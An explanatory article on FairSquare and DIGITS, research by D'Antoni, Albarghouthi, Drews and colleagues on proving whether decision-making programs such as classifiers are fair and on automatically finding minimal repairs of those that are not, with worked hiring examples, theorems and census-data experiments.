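# Loris D'Antoni's work on automatically repairing unfair decision-making programs

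## Fairness as something a program can be proved to have: FairSquare, 2017

Employers, banks and courts use programs to help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and how long a sentence should be. Some of these programs are rules that people wrote. Many are classifiers, which a machine-learning algorithm fits to past cases and which then sort new cases into classes such as "hire" and "do not hire". Either kind can favour one group over another, even without reading the attribute that separates the groups, because other attributes often vary with it. Most computer scientists who study the problem try to learn a fair classifier from data. Loris D'Antoni and his co-authors instead started from an existing program. They wanted to prove whether it is fair and, if it is not, to find a small change that makes it fair.

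D'Antoni is a professor of computer science at the University of California San Diego. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania and taught at the University of Wisconsin–Madison until 2024. According to his UC San Diego faculty profile, his research aims to help people write software they can trust. He did the work on fairness at Wisconsin with his colleague Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Drews, a doctoral student they both advised. Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research joined them on the part of the work that checks whether a program is fair, which produced a tool named FairSquare.

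### A program, a population and an inequality

Program verification is the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs, for instance that a program never divides by zero. Such a proof needs a precondition, which describes the inputs the program may receive, and a postcondition, which must hold of the result. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016), a short workshop paper, puts questions of fairness into this form. The program being verified is a decision program, which maps a person's attributes to yes or no. The precondition is a population model, a small program that defines a probability distribution over the people to whom the decision program will be applied. The postcondition is a fairness condition, an inequality over the probabilities of outcomes.

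The population model was unusual because earlier definitions judged a program against a particular dataset, which left open whether the dataset represented the population. The workshop paper proposed that a government agency could publish a population model, made from census data for example, and that any organisation with a consequential decision program would have to measure the program's fairness against it. Whether anyone can write a good enough model for this is disputed.

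A very small example comes from the group's 2017 paper on repair, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, in *Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty*. The decision program receives an applicant's minority status and the rank of the applicant's university, and it hires anyone from a university ranked 1 to 10:

```
hire(min, urank):
    return 1 <= urank <= 10
```

It never uses the minority status. In the population model, 10% of applicants belong to the minority. University ranks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 15 for minority applicants and on 10 for everyone else. The fairness condition is

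P(hired | minority) / P(hired | not minority) > 0.8

The left-hand side is the selection-rate ratio, and the figure of 0.8 comes from US employment guidelines.

One can check this case by hand. For a minority applicant, the ranks from 1 to 10 run from 1.4 to 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, and a normal variable falls in that range with probability 0.228. For anyone else, they run from 0.9 standard deviations below the mean up to the mean itself, which has probability 0.316. The ratio is 0.228/0.316, or about 0.72, so the program fails. The paper prints "∼ 0.6", which is the result of dropping the lower limit of 1 and so also hiring applicants to whom the toy model gives a zero or negative rank. The program fails either way. The 10% share of minority applicants does not affect the ratio, which compares rates within each group.

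### Group fairness, individual fairness

The hiring condition is an instance of group fairness. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, the full account of the tool, write the general form as

P(yes | protected group) / P(yes | everyone else) > 1 − ε

where ε is a small constant that the user picks. As it stands the inequality is one-sided, and a program that strongly favours the protected group passes. Requiring the same of the ratio turned upside down closes that gap and gives what the literature calls demographic parity. A user can also count only qualified applicants on both sides.

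Individual fairness is a different idea, that similar people should get the same decision. For two people v₁ and v₂ who receive decisions r₁ and r₂, one way to write it is

P(r₁ = r₂ | v₁ and v₂ are similar) > 1 − ε

Individual fairness requires a definition of "similar" people. It is also harder to prove, because the proof has to cover two runs of the program at once. Verification researchers handle this by joining two copies of the program into one. FairSquare's notation can express individual fairness, but the published experiments all concern group fairness.

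D'Antoni and his co-authors do not choose among these definitions, granting that each has merits and shortcomings. They describe their contribution as casting fairness in a form that a machine can reason about. Albarghouthi, in *Fairification*, a blog post of May 2017, likewise did not claim that the 0.8 condition was the most desirable one, even for the hiring example. Leaving the choice of definition to others seems reasonable, but it means that a proof from FairSquare is only as good as the definition and the population model it uses.

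### From two programs to one region

Checking a group fairness condition requires the probabilities of a few events, such as "the applicant belongs to the minority and gets the job". These probabilities don't need to be exact. If the ratio of the minority's hiring rate to the majority's must exceed 0.8, showing that it lies between 0.70 and 0.75 is enough to prove that the program fails the condition.

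FairSquare first chains the two programs, so that the population model generates an applicant and the decision program evaluates that applicant. The outcome then depends only on the random draws in the population model. In the hiring example there are two draws, one for minority status and one for a number g from the normal distribution centred on 10. A minority applicant's rank is g + 5, so the program hires that applicant exactly when 1 ≤ g + 5 ≤ 10, or when g lies between −4 and 5. FairSquare does this translation automatically for programs that consist of assignments, arithmetic and if-statements, producing one logical formula about the random draws. Decision trees, support vector machines (which compare a weighted sum of attributes with a constant) and small neural networks can all be written as such programs. General loops cannot, but a loop with a fixed number of rounds can be written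 out in full.

With n numerical draws, the formula describes a region in n-dimensional space. The probability of the event is the volume of that region, weighted by how likely the draws are at each point:

P(event) = ∫ over the region of p₁(x₁) · p₂(x₂) · … · pₙ(xₙ) dx₁ … dxₙ

For the hiring program, once minority status is fixed, the region is an interval, and a table of the normal distribution gives its probability. A support vector machine is harder to handle because its weighted sum cuts the space along a slanted plane. No general method computes such integrals exactly. Even without weighting by probability, computing the volume of a solid with flat faces belongs to a class of counting problems with no known fast algorithm.

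### Filling the region with boxes

Boxes, which are regions with constant limits in every dimension, are the exception. If the draws are independent, a box's probability is the product of one-dimensional probabilities, each of which comes from a standard function. FairSquare therefore fills the region whose probability it needs with boxes. It finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a tool that either finds values satisfying a logical formula with arithmetic or proves that none exist.

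Take the region x ≥ y ≥ 0, a wedge between the horizontal axis and the diagonal. The unknowns that go to the solver are the edges of a box, which runs from l_x to u_x in one direction and from l_y to u_y in the other. The box lies inside the wedge if every point in it satisfies x ≥ y ≥ 0. A preliminary algebraic step, quantifier elimination, removes the words "every point" and leaves plain inequalities between the edges:

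l_x < u_x, l_y < u_y, l_y ≥ 0, l_x ≥ u_y

Each solution is a box inside the wedge. For example, one box has x from 5 to 7 and y from 0 to 5, and another has x from 8 to 10 and y from 5 to 7. After finding a box, FairSquare adds a constraint that every later box must lie entirely to one side of it in at least one dimension. The boxes therefore cannot overlap, so the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of the region.

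Boxes outside the region, where the formula is false, give the upper bound, because the region's probability is at most 1 minus their total probability. Suppose x and y are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The wedge then has a probability of exactly one eighth. The two boxes inside it have a total probability of about 0.016, which is a poor lower bound. Outside the wedge, the points with negative y form an unbounded box of probability 0.5, and those with negative x and positive y form another of probability 0.25. The wedge's probability is therefore at most 0.25. Adding boxes inside and outside the wedge narrows the gap between the bounds.

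FairSquare does this for each probability in the fairness condition, one round of boxes at a time, and recomputes the bounds on the ratio after each round. It stops when the lower bound passes the threshold, which proves the program fair, or when the upper bound drops below it, which proves the program unfair.

### Steering the solver to large boxes

Without further constraints, the solver returns any box that fits. It could keep returning thin boxes forever from far out in the tail of the distribution, where there is almost no probability. Ideally, it would return the box with the most probability at each step, but no solver can maximise an integral over a bell curve.

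FairSquare gets around this by replacing each bell curve, during the search only, with a step function that looks like a coarse bar chart. The area under a bar chart between two edges is a sum of widths times heights, which an SMT solver can handle. FairSquare then requires each side of the box to cover at least a certain amount of this approximate probability. The requirement starts at 1, meaning all of the probability, and shrinks by a fixed factor whenever the solver finds no box that meets it, so FairSquare tends to find large boxes first.

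Another routine extends each box, one direction at a time, until it reaches the boundary of the region or extends to infinity. In the wedge, the box that spans x from 5 to 7 can extend to the right without limit, which raises its probability from 0.013 to 0.059.

These devices made a large difference on the two programs with published convergence plots. Without the stretching, and with either no step function or a single flat step, the bounds on the ratio did not come within the range 0.01 to 4 in 30 rounds. With the stretching, a five-step function did slightly better than a flat one, and using none did substantially worse.

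### Why the verdict is reliable

The method is sound, meaning that it never issues a false proof. The step functions affect only which box FairSquare picks next. To add a box to the total, FairSquare uses the true distribution, works in exact fractions and rounds the one approximate quantity down, so each sum stays below the true probability. Albarghouthi and his co-authors had pointed out in the 2016 workshop paper that the boxes can also serve as a certificate. An outsider can check that each box lies where it should and add up the volumes without repeating the search.

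The method is also complete, with one exception. Suppose some part of the region with positive probability stayed uncovered forever. That part would contain a box of positive size under the step functions. Because the total available is finite, the solver would eventually run out of other boxes that large and, as the size requirement shrank, would have to return this one. The bounds therefore converge on the true value. (A bell curve never quite reaches zero and a step function does, so the full argument divides the space into infinitely many pieces and works on all of them in turn.) The exception is when the true ratio exactly equals the threshold. The bounds may then approach it from both sides forever, and the method never reaches a verdict. Drews's 2020 dissertation, *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*, defines this exception more carefully than the original paper. Rounding down adds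 a small further chance that the method never finishes.

Completeness of this kind comes with no time limit. How long a proof takes is a matter for experiment.

### Thirty-nine problems from census data

In the FairSquare paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues trained eleven programs to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using a census income dataset common in fairness research. They imagined an employer using such a program to set salaries, and required that women receive the high salary at more than 0.85 times the rate of men. They also made two more programs by correcting a decision tree and a support vector machine by hand.

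They paired all thirteen with three population models inferred from the same data. The first treats every attribute as independent. The second is a Bayesian network, in which some attributes depend on others, and the third is the same network with an added inequality between two of the variables. FairSquare had 900 seconds for each problem.

| Program | Accuracy | Independent | Network | Network with inequality |
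|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 4 conditionals | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Tree, 14 conditionals | 0.71 | fair | fair | fair |
| Tree, 16 conditionals (dt16) | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| dt16, corrected by hand | 0.76 | fair | fair | fair |
| Tree, 44 conditionals | 0.82 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Support vector machine, 3 variables | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
| Support vector machine, 4 variables (svm4) | 0.79 | fair | unfair | unfair |
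| svm4, corrected by hand | 0.78 | fair | fair | fair |
| Support vector machine, 5 variables | 0.79 | fair | unfair | no verdict |
| Support vector machine, 6 variables | 0.79 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |
| Neural network, 2 inputs, 1 hidden node | 0.65 | fair | fair | fair |
| Neural network, 2 inputs, 2 hidden nodes | 0.67 | fair | fair | fair |
| Neural network, 3 inputs, 2 hidden nodes | 0.74 | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

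The tool settled 32 of the 39 problems, 21 as fair and 11 as unfair. The count of fair verdicts somewhat overstates how fair the programs are, because 11 of the 21 come from the independent model. In that model, which serves as a baseline, no attribute carries any information about sex, so a program that ignores sex passes automatically. Under the plain network, FairSquare reached a verdict on nine of the eleven programs as learned and found six of them unfair. The three that passed were the least accurate of the eleven.

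None of the trees uses a person's sex as an input. Yet three of the four learned trees went from fair to unfair when only the population model changed. This is probably the most useful result in the table for someone who thinks that deleting the sensitive attribute is enough to make a program fair. It also shows how much the fairness result depends on the choice of population model.

### Where it beat other tools, and where it failed

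Two existing tools accepted the same kind of problem and gave exact guarantees. PSI computes a symbolic expression for the distribution of a program's results. VC, whose approach is closer to FairSquare's, bounds the probability of each path through a program with boxes inside and around it. Under the plain network, FairSquare solved 11 of the 13 problems, while PSI and VC each solved three, all of them decision trees. With the added inequality, FairSquare solved ten and the other two solved none. Most trees compare one attribute at a time with a constant, so the edges of their regions are parallel to the axes. When a condition combines several attributes, the boundary slants, VC's bounds become loose, and PSI's integrals often have no closed form.

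VC did better on its own test programs. Three of these have thousands of paths, and VC computed their probabilities within two hours, while FairSquare's quantifier elimination did not finish in that time. Two others contain loops of 5 and 10 iterations. FairSquare could handle only 4 and 7 unrolled iterations, respectively, and paths that end that early have probability zero, so it had nothing to measure. VC picks out likely paths and ignores the rest for as long as it can. FairSquare encodes every path at once, which works for classifiers with a few dozen branches but is impractical for programs with thousands.

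Program size was also a problem in the census experiment. FairSquare could not reach a verdict on the support vector machine with six variables under any of the three models. Under the independent model, it had only narrowed the ratio to between 0.02 and 35.3 after 900 seconds. The largest neural network it verified had two inputs and two hidden nodes, and Drews later wrote that the encodings had not scaled well to neural networks. The tree with 44 conditionals took 73 seconds under the independent model and almost twelve minutes under the network model with the inequality. FairSquare in 2017 was therefore a checker for small classifiers, and any method that had to check thousands of candidate programs would need to use it sparingly.

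### Two corrections by hand

The corrected programs in the table are rough forms of affirmative action. The corrected dt16 gives women a 15% chance that a low-salary decision will be changed to a high-salary one. The corrected svm4 moves the dividing line so that a high salary is more likely. Both programs then passed under every population model, but accuracy fell by 3 percentage points for the tree and 1 for the support vector machine.

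These losses are modest, but the researchers had picked the changes themselves, and FairSquare could only confirm that a given change was sufficient. It could not propose a change or tell whether a smaller one would have been enough. In their 2016 workshop paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues had already said they were working on how to find the smallest change that makes an unfair program fair.

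## The 2017 repair method and its guarantee

In their 2017 repair paper, Albarghouthi and colleagues framed the search for the smallest change as an optimisation problem. They start with an unfair decision program, a population model and a fairness condition, and they add a repair model, which is the set of programs that a repair may choose from. The task is to find, among the programs in the repair model that meet the fairness condition, the one at the smallest semantic distance from the original. Semantic distance is the probability that two programs decide differently about the same person x from the population model:

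distance(A, B) = P(A(x) ≠ B(x))

If distance from the original program didn't matter, a program that hires everyone would solve the problem. Its selection-rate ratio is exactly 1, so it meets the fairness condition, but it is useless to an employer. In the hiring example, it reverses the original decision for 69% of applicants, so almost any other fair program is closer to the original.

The repair model for the hiring program keeps its structure and leaves both limits open:

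```
hire(min, urank):
    return LOW <= urank <= HIGH
```

LOW and HIGH are holes, constants that the repair may change. Albarghouthi noted in his blog post that one could also leave instructions and branches open, but the implementation changes only numbers. The hiring program has no constant attached to minority status, so no repair in this model can take that status into account. Such a model would also exclude the researchers' hand-corrected decision tree, which gave women a second chance at a high salary.

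### What came from Qlose

D'Antoni had worked on small repairs before, when he helped build Qlose, a 2016 tool that corrects students' programming exercises. Suppose a student's loop searches a string for a given character but stops one position too early. One fix changes "less than" to "less than or equal to" in the loop's condition. Another replaces the comparison inside the loop with a check for whether the character sought is a question mark, which happens to give the right answer on every test case. Both fixes change a single expression, so they tie on the number of edits. Qlose also compares the runs of the old and new programs step by step, and it ranks the first fix higher because the loop still works as the student intended.

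The 2017 method keeps two ideas from Qlose, the holes in the code and the penalty for changing behaviour, though it compares only final decisions, while Qlose compares whole runs. It could not keep the rest because Qlose needs test cases with known correct outputs. Nobody has these for a fair hiring program, because the fairness condition constrains the hiring rates of two groups but doesn't specify which applicants should get a different decision.

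### Repairs of the hiring program

The repair paper illustrates the problem with three repairs, and Albarghouthi's blog post uses a fourth, ranks 1 to 15. Working out the normal probabilities for these and a few other programs gives the following values:

| Ranks hired | Selection-rate ratio | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (original) | 0.72 | 0 |
| 10 to 15 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 17 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
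| 0 to 15 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 1 to 15 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 1 to 13.8 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| everyone | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The program with limits 10 and 15 has a perfect ratio, but it rejects everyone from the nine best universities. Its distance from the original program rules it out. Of the paper's three repairs (10 to 15, 5 to 17 and 0 to 15), the last is the closest to the original. Keeping the lower limit at 1 brings it closer still, as does lowering the upper limit from 15 until the ratio is just above 0.8, which happens near 13.8. At 13.7 the program is unfair again. The best repair therefore lies at the edge of the set of fair programs, which later causes problems for the theory.

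A program that hires applicants from universities ranked 6 to 10 also meets the condition, and its semantic distance is 0.155, close to the 0.148 of the program that hires from ranks 1 to 13.8. Yet it hires 15% of applicants instead of 45%, and it rejects everyone from the top five universities. Semantic distance counts a job lost the same as a job gained, so it barely distinguishes between reaching fairness by hiring more people and reaching it by hiring fewer. A user who cares about the difference has to include it in the condition, for instance as a minimum overall hiring rate. The 2017 definition allows a single inequality, while the 2019 follow-up accepts combinations of several.

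### Sampling people and trying out their labels

Solving this problem directly would mean choosing constants while also computing probabilities that depend on them. This is at least as hard as a problem from probabilistic planning for which no fast algorithm exists. The researchers' method, distribution-guided inductive synthesis (DIGITS), separates the two tasks. An SMT solver chooses the constants without using probabilities, and a checker computes probabilities for programs whose constants are already fixed.

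The basic version works as follows:

1. Draw n people at random from the population model.
2. Go through the labellings of these people, where a labelling assigns yes or no to each of them.
3. For each labelling, ask the SMT solver for constants that make the program produce exactly those decisions. If there are none, go on to the next labelling.
4. Check whether the resulting program meets the fairness condition, and measure its distance from the original.
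5. Return the closest fair program, or report failure if no candidate is fair.

If two applicants come from universities ranked 12 and 17, hiring the first and rejecting the second requires LOW ≤ 12 ≤ HIGH and either 17 < LOW or 17 > HIGH. The solver could use the limits 0 and 15. To hire both, it could use 5 and 17. If a third applicant comes from a university ranked 15, no pair of limits hires the first two and rejects the third, so that labelling yields no program.

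The same step works for a support vector machine. Once DIGITS has sampled a person, the attributes in the weighted sum are known numbers and only the weights are unknown. Each label therefore becomes a linear inequality, which SMT solvers handle well.

The original program has already decided about each sampled person, but some of those decisions have to change, and nobody knows which. If DIGITS tries every labelling, it must at some point try the one that the ideal repair would produce.

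Many choices of constants usually fit a labelling, and an arbitrary one may lie far from the original. The implementation therefore asks the solver to keep the following cost approximately as small as possible, where cᵢ is the original value of a constant and hᵢ the new one:

cost = Σ |hᵢ − cᵢ| / |cᵢ|

This cost is a rule of thumb and doesn't always match semantic distance. Raising the upper limit from 10 to 13.8 has a cost of 0.38, while raising the lower limit from 1 to 6 has a cost of 5, even though the two changes affect nearly the same share of applicants. The cost influences only which program the solver proposes, and DIGITS still ranks the candidates by semantic distance.

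Proving every candidate fair or unfair with FairSquare would take too long, so the implementation estimates probabilities by sampling during the search, which is enough to settle the obvious cases. FairSquare then verifies the program that DIGITS is about to return. The researchers chose FairSquare because it is sound and complete. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), an early paper on the tool, claims both properties. A bad estimate may make the search miss a good repair, but the final proof prevents it from presenting an unfair program as fair. However, verification is hardest when a program's ratio is close to the threshold, where the best repairs tend to be. To prove that ranks 1 to 13.8 are fair, FairSquare would have to determine a ratio of 0.8007 precisely enough to exclude 0.8.

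### A tree of partial labellings

With n people there are 2ⁿ labellings, more than a million for n = 20. DIGITS avoids most of the work by adding people one at a time and arranging the labellings in a binary tree. Each level of the tree corresponds to one sampled person, and each node has branches for "no" and "yes". A node therefore represents a labelling of the people sampled up to that level, and it stores a program that produces that labelling.

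Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Efficient Synthesis with Probabilistic Constraints*, illustrate the tree with a small problem. The inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A program answers yes if x lies between 0 and a constant a, which is the only hole. The program must answer yes with a probability of at least one half, so a must be at least 0.5. The original program has a = 0.3 and fails this condition.

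The root of the tree holds the original program. Suppose the first sample is 0.4. The original program returns "no" for 0.4, so the "no" branch keeps a = 0.3 without calling the solver. For the "yes" branch, the solver must find an a of at least 0.4, and it might return a = 1.

Let the second sample be 0.6. Below the node with a = 0.3, the "no" branch again inherits its parent's program. The "yes" branch would need a program that returns no for 0.4 and yes for 0.6, which is impossible, so DIGITS abandons that branch and all its descendants. Below the node with a = 1, the "yes" branch inherits a = 1, and for the "no" branch the solver might find a = 0.5.

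After three solver calls, the tree holds the candidates 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Both 0.5 and 1 meet the condition, and DIGITS chooses 0.5 because it is closer to the original, at a distance of 0.2. No fair program is closer. DIGITS found it this early partly by luck, since the solver could just as well have returned 0.45, which fits the same two labels but is unfair. The best repair so far would then have been a = 1, at a distance of 0.7, and DIGITS would have needed more samples to improve on it.

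Inheritance works at every node, because the parent's program must give the next person one of the two labels. It halves the number of solver calls and avoids a fairness check each time, since the inherited program has already been checked. The tree also removes the need to choose n beforehand. After finishing a level, DIGITS draws another person and continues, and a user can stop it at any time and take the best repair found.

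DIGITS also uses one failed labelling to rule out others. When an SMT solver finds that a set of constraints has no solution, it can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the constraints that contradict one another. In the hiring example, suppose the solver finds no solution for a labelling of twenty applicants. The core may consist of just three labels: yes for rank 12, no for rank 15 and yes for rank 17. DIGITS stores the core and skips every other labelling that contains those three labels.

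### How many people are enough

In the example with a single constant a, the tree always holds one candidate value for each gap between neighbouring samples. The gaps shrink as samples accumulate, so some candidate must come close to any desired value. The convergence theorem generalises this to repair models with many holes.

The guarantee requires a measure of how flexible a repair model is, and the researchers used the VC dimension from learning theory. The VC dimension of a set of programs is the size of the largest set of inputs that the programs can label in every possible way. It is 1 for the programs with the single constant a, which can give one input either label but cannot reject the smaller of two inputs and accept the larger. It is 2 for the hiring program with two open limits, because for any three applicants there is a yes, no, yes pattern that the program cannot produce. Straight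 lines that divide a plane have VC dimension 3. Every repair model made by leaving constants open in a loop-free program with linear arithmetic has a finite VC dimension, so requiring one restricts the method very little.

The other condition, α-robustness, concerns fairness. A program is α-robust if every program in the repair model within distance α of it also meets the fairness condition. For example, the program with rank limits of 1 and 15 is 0.04-robust because any other pair of limits that changes the decision for at most 4% of applicants still gives a ratio above 0.8.

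Suppose, then, that the repair model has VC dimension k and contains some α-robust program. Choose an accuracy ε no larger than α and an acceptable probability of failure δ. If the number of samples is at least

n = (1/ε) · (4 log₂(2/δ) + 8k log₂(13/ε))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, DIGITS will consider a fair program that lies within distance ε of the robust one.

The main idea of the proof comes from learning theory. The robust program is called the target here. With this many random samples, it is very likely that every program in the repair model that differs from the target by more than ε also disagrees with it about at least one sampled person. Learning theorists call such a sample an ε-net. DIGITS tries every labelling that the repair model can produce, including the target's own. The program that the solver returns for that labelling agrees with the target about everyone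 in the sample, so if the sample is an ε-net, the program is within ε of the target. Since ε is at most α and the target is α-robust, the returned program is fair. The target need not be known in advance, and the argument holds whichever of the fitting programs the solver returns.

For the hiring program, with k = 2 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,000 samples. Reducing δ to 0.01 for greater certainty raises the number only to about 3,200. Greater accuracy takes many more samples, about 18,700 for ε = 0.01 with δ back at 0.05. These are worst-case figures for any population model and any solver, so a particular search may do well with far fewer. The theorem also assumes that every fairness check is correct, which the sampled estimates used during the search cannot ensure.

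### Why the best repair is out of the theorem's reach

The best repair is usually unsuitable as the target because it is not robust. If every program near it were fair, there would normally be a fair program slightly closer to the original, which would be a better repair. In the hiring example, ranks 1 to 13.8 fail the condition if the upper limit is reduced slightly.

A best repair may not exist, because the condition requires a ratio above 0.8. For any upper limit that meets the condition, a slightly smaller one does too. These limits approach about 13.77, which gives a ratio of exactly 0.8 and so fails. The researchers therefore treat the program with that limit as the ideal, even though it is not a solution.

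What survives is a guarantee relative to the robust programs. Let Δ be the distance from the ideal to the nearest α-robust program. In the form given in his dissertation by Drews, the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, DIGITS returns a fair program whose distance from the original satisfies

distance(output) ≤ distance(ideal) + Δ + ε

In the hiring example, the ideal program is at a distance of 0.146. If the target is the robust program with ranks 1 to 15, ε can be 0.04, and about 3,900 samples guarantee a repair at a distance of at most 0.23. A target nearer the edge, such as ranks 1 to 14.05, lowers the guaranteed distance to about 0.17, but it is only 0.01-robust and so needs 18,700 samples. As long as there are robust programs arbitrarily close to the ideal, choosing such targets can bring the guaranteed distance as close to the smallest distance as one likes, but the number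 of samples needed grows rapidly.

The original paper instead stated the bound as a limit on how far the output can be from the ideal program. The hiring example shows why that does not follow. DIGITS returns whichever fair candidate is closest to the original. This might be a program much like ranks 6 to 10, which is almost as close to the original as the ideal is but disagrees with the ideal about roughly 30% of applicants. Drews's version guarantees only that the repair changes few decisions, not which ones it changes.

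In the 2019 paper, Drews and colleagues define the problem with the weaker aim of finding a fair program that is at most ε further from the original than any α-robust program is. They no longer seek the ideal repair, only what the theorem can guarantee.

The guarantee does not apply if the repair model contains no robust programs. A very narrow condition, such as one that requires almost exactly equal hiring rates, could cause this because hardly any choice of constants would meet it. If DIGITS processes all the samples required for a given α and finds no fair program, the theorem lets the user conclude, with confidence 1 − δ, that the repair model contains no α-robust program. The user then has a reason to open more holes or relax the condition, though more holes usually mean a higher VC dimension and therefore more samples.

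## What the experiments showed, and the faster search of 2019

Albarghouthi and colleagues tried DIGITS on six programs from the census experiment that FairSquare had found unfair: three decision trees and three linear support vector machines. The threshold for the selection-rate ratio was again 0.85. Most of the programs fell short of it because they relied heavily on capital gain, which is closely correlated with sex in this dataset.

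The programs were small, between 20 and 100 lines of code each, including the population model. According to the paper, they use at most three attributes, although the largest support vector machine has five weights, one per attribute.

DIGITS had 600 seconds for each problem. The researchers varied the number of holes in the support vector machines, which made 18 problems in all. The machine called svm4, for instance, compares

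c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄

with zero, and at first all five constants were holes. The researchers then fixed the weights one at a time, starting with the attribute that carries the least information about sex, until only the offset c₀ was still open. The results for the trees and for svm4 were as follows:

| Program | Holes | People sampled | Candidate programs | Distance of best repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
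| dt16 | 5 | 50 | 1,903 | 0.098 |
| dt44 | 3 | 91 | 1,741 | 0.030 |
| dt4 | 2 | 79 | 1,746 | 0.140 |
| svm4 | 5 | 10 | 508 | 0.197 |
| svm4 | 4 | 13 | 1,018 | 0.204 |
| svm4 | 3 | 22 | 1,424 | 0.195 |
| svm4 | 2 | 83 | 1,674 | 0.040 |
| svm4 | 1 | 628 | 629 | 0.044 |

DIGITS found a repair for every one of the 18 problems. The best changed 3% of decisions and the worst about 20%.

### Why more freedom gave worse repairs

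Any repair of svm4 that uses two holes is also possible with five, since the other three constants can keep their old values. The best five-hole repair is therefore at a distance of 0.040 or less. With five holes, DIGITS got no closer than 0.197 in ten minutes.

A more flexible program can produce more labellings, and DIGITS has to try them all before it adds another person. With five holes, svm4 could produce 508 of the 1,024 possible labellings of ten people. When c₀ is the only hole, each person's weighted sum is fixed and the repair only moves the cut-off, so it can produce at most 11 labellings of ten people.

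Each solver call also takes longer when there are more holes to fill. For the largest support vector machine, a call averages about 1.6 seconds with six holes and 0.3 seconds with one, including the checks on the candidates. The stored contradictions, which let DIGITS skip impossible labellings, hardly help with six holes. They saved only three calls before the search ended after eight people. They become useful only when many labellings are impossible, which requires more people than the VC dimension.

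Two holes gave the closest repair for all three support vector machines, at distances of 0.046, 0.040 and 0.056. With only one hole, DIGITS could sample about seven times as many people, but the distances rose to 0.060, 0.044 and 0.067. The one-hole repair model limited how close the repairs could get, because it could only move the cut-off and could not reduce the weight on an attribute closely tied to sex.

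Small differences in these figures probably mean little. All the published distances are multiples of 0.0005, which suggests that the researchers estimated them from 2,000 simulated people. If so, 0.040 and 0.044 are within sampling error of each other. The best distance also depends on which people are randomly chosen for the search. When the researchers repeated the search on dt44 with 20 random seeds, the best distance varied widely from run to run at small sample sizes and much less at larger ones. In the same runs, asking the solver for small changes to the constants led to good repairs sooner.

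### Far fewer samples than the theorem asks for

Across the 18 problems, DIGITS completed between 8 and 661 samples, far fewer than the convergence bound requires. For these support vector machines, the VC dimension equals the number of holes, so an accuracy of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires about 1,700 samples for one hole and 6,800 for five. The longest search had one hole, and its 661 samples were enough for an accuracy of only about 0.115, nearly twice the distance of the repair it found.

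The theorem guarantees nothing for the shortest search. With six holes, the formula requires about 200 samples even at ε = 1, an accuracy so loose that every program meets it, and DIGITS had eight samples. The evidence that the method finds close repairs therefore comes from the measured distances, and for most of the support vector machine problems, nothing rules out a much closer repair.

A better repair of dt16 was already known. The researchers' hand-corrected version changes 15% of the low-salary decisions given to women and nothing else, so its distance from the original is at most 0.15 times the share of women in the population. Unless women make up more than 65% of the population, that distance is smaller than the 0.098 that DIGITS achieved. DIGITS could not have found this correction, which lies outside its repair model.

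### What distance implies for accuracy

The paper reports how many decisions each repair changes but not how accurate the repaired programs are. The two are related. Where the old and new programs agree, they are both right or both wrong. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, since there are only two possible answers. Hence

accuracy(new) − accuracy(old) = P(they differ and new is right) − P(they differ and old is right)

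The two probabilities on the right add up to the semantic distance, so accuracy can rise or fall by at most that distance.

Drews reports that the original svm4 was 79% accurate on its training data. If that figure also held under the population model, the two-hole repair would be at least 75% accurate, while the five-hole repair could be as low as 59%. For dt44, which was originally 82% accurate, the lower limit would be 79%. These lower limits assume that the original program was right about every person whose decision changed. If svm4 was right about 79% of them, its overall rate, the two-hole repair would lose only about 2 percentage points.

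The limits depend on measuring distance and accuracy on the same population. The researchers measured distance under a model inferred from the census data but accuracy on the data themselves, so the limits are reliable only to the extent that the model matches the data.

### Why the search is polynomial

In 2017 the tree of partial labellings worked well, but nobody had proved that it would keep the search small. For dt16, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) ways to label a sample of 50 people, and DIGITS searched them with 2,967 solver calls. Drews and colleagues proved in 2019 that the number of calls grows only polynomially with the number of people sampled.

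After m people, the surviving branches of the tree correspond exactly to the labellings that the repair model can produce. Because of inheritance, each branch needs only one solver call for the next person, so the number of calls at each level equals the number of labellings that survived the previous level.

Take the programs that answer yes when x lies between 0 and a. The sampled points divide the line into m + 1 gaps, and only the gap that contains a matters, so m + 1 labellings survive. The total number of calls is

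1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2

or 1,275 for m = 50. A support vector machine with only its offset open works in the same way. For svm4 with 628 people the formula gives 197,506, which matches the 2017 results exactly, if one includes the 99% of calls that the stored contradictions made unnecessary.

For other repair models, the proof uses the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a result from 1972. If a class of programs has VC dimension d, then for any m ≥ d it can label m inputs in at most

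(em/d)^d

ways, where e is about 2.718. This grows like m^d instead of 2^m. Adding up the calls over m levels gives at most a constant times m^(d+1), which computer scientists write as O(m^(d+1)).

For 20 applicants, the hiring program with two open limits can produce 211 of the roughly one million possible labellings, and finding them takes at most 1,350 calls. The number of calls grows polynomially with the number of samples, but the roughly 3,000 samples required by the convergence bound in that example could still take up to 4.5 billion calls, not counting any that stored contradictions make unnecessary. The exponent also rises with each weight left open in a support vector machine, from 2 with one hole to 6 with five, which is why the extra holes in svm4 reduce the search depth so much.

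### Skipping labellings that differ too much

Many of the surviving labellings are still not worth trying. If the original program rejects everyone in a sample of 100, a program that accepts all 100 almost certainly differs greatly from the original and is unlikely to be the best repair. τ-DIGITS, which Drews and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sets a threshold τ and skips any labelling that differs from the original program's decisions for more than a fraction τ of the people sampled.

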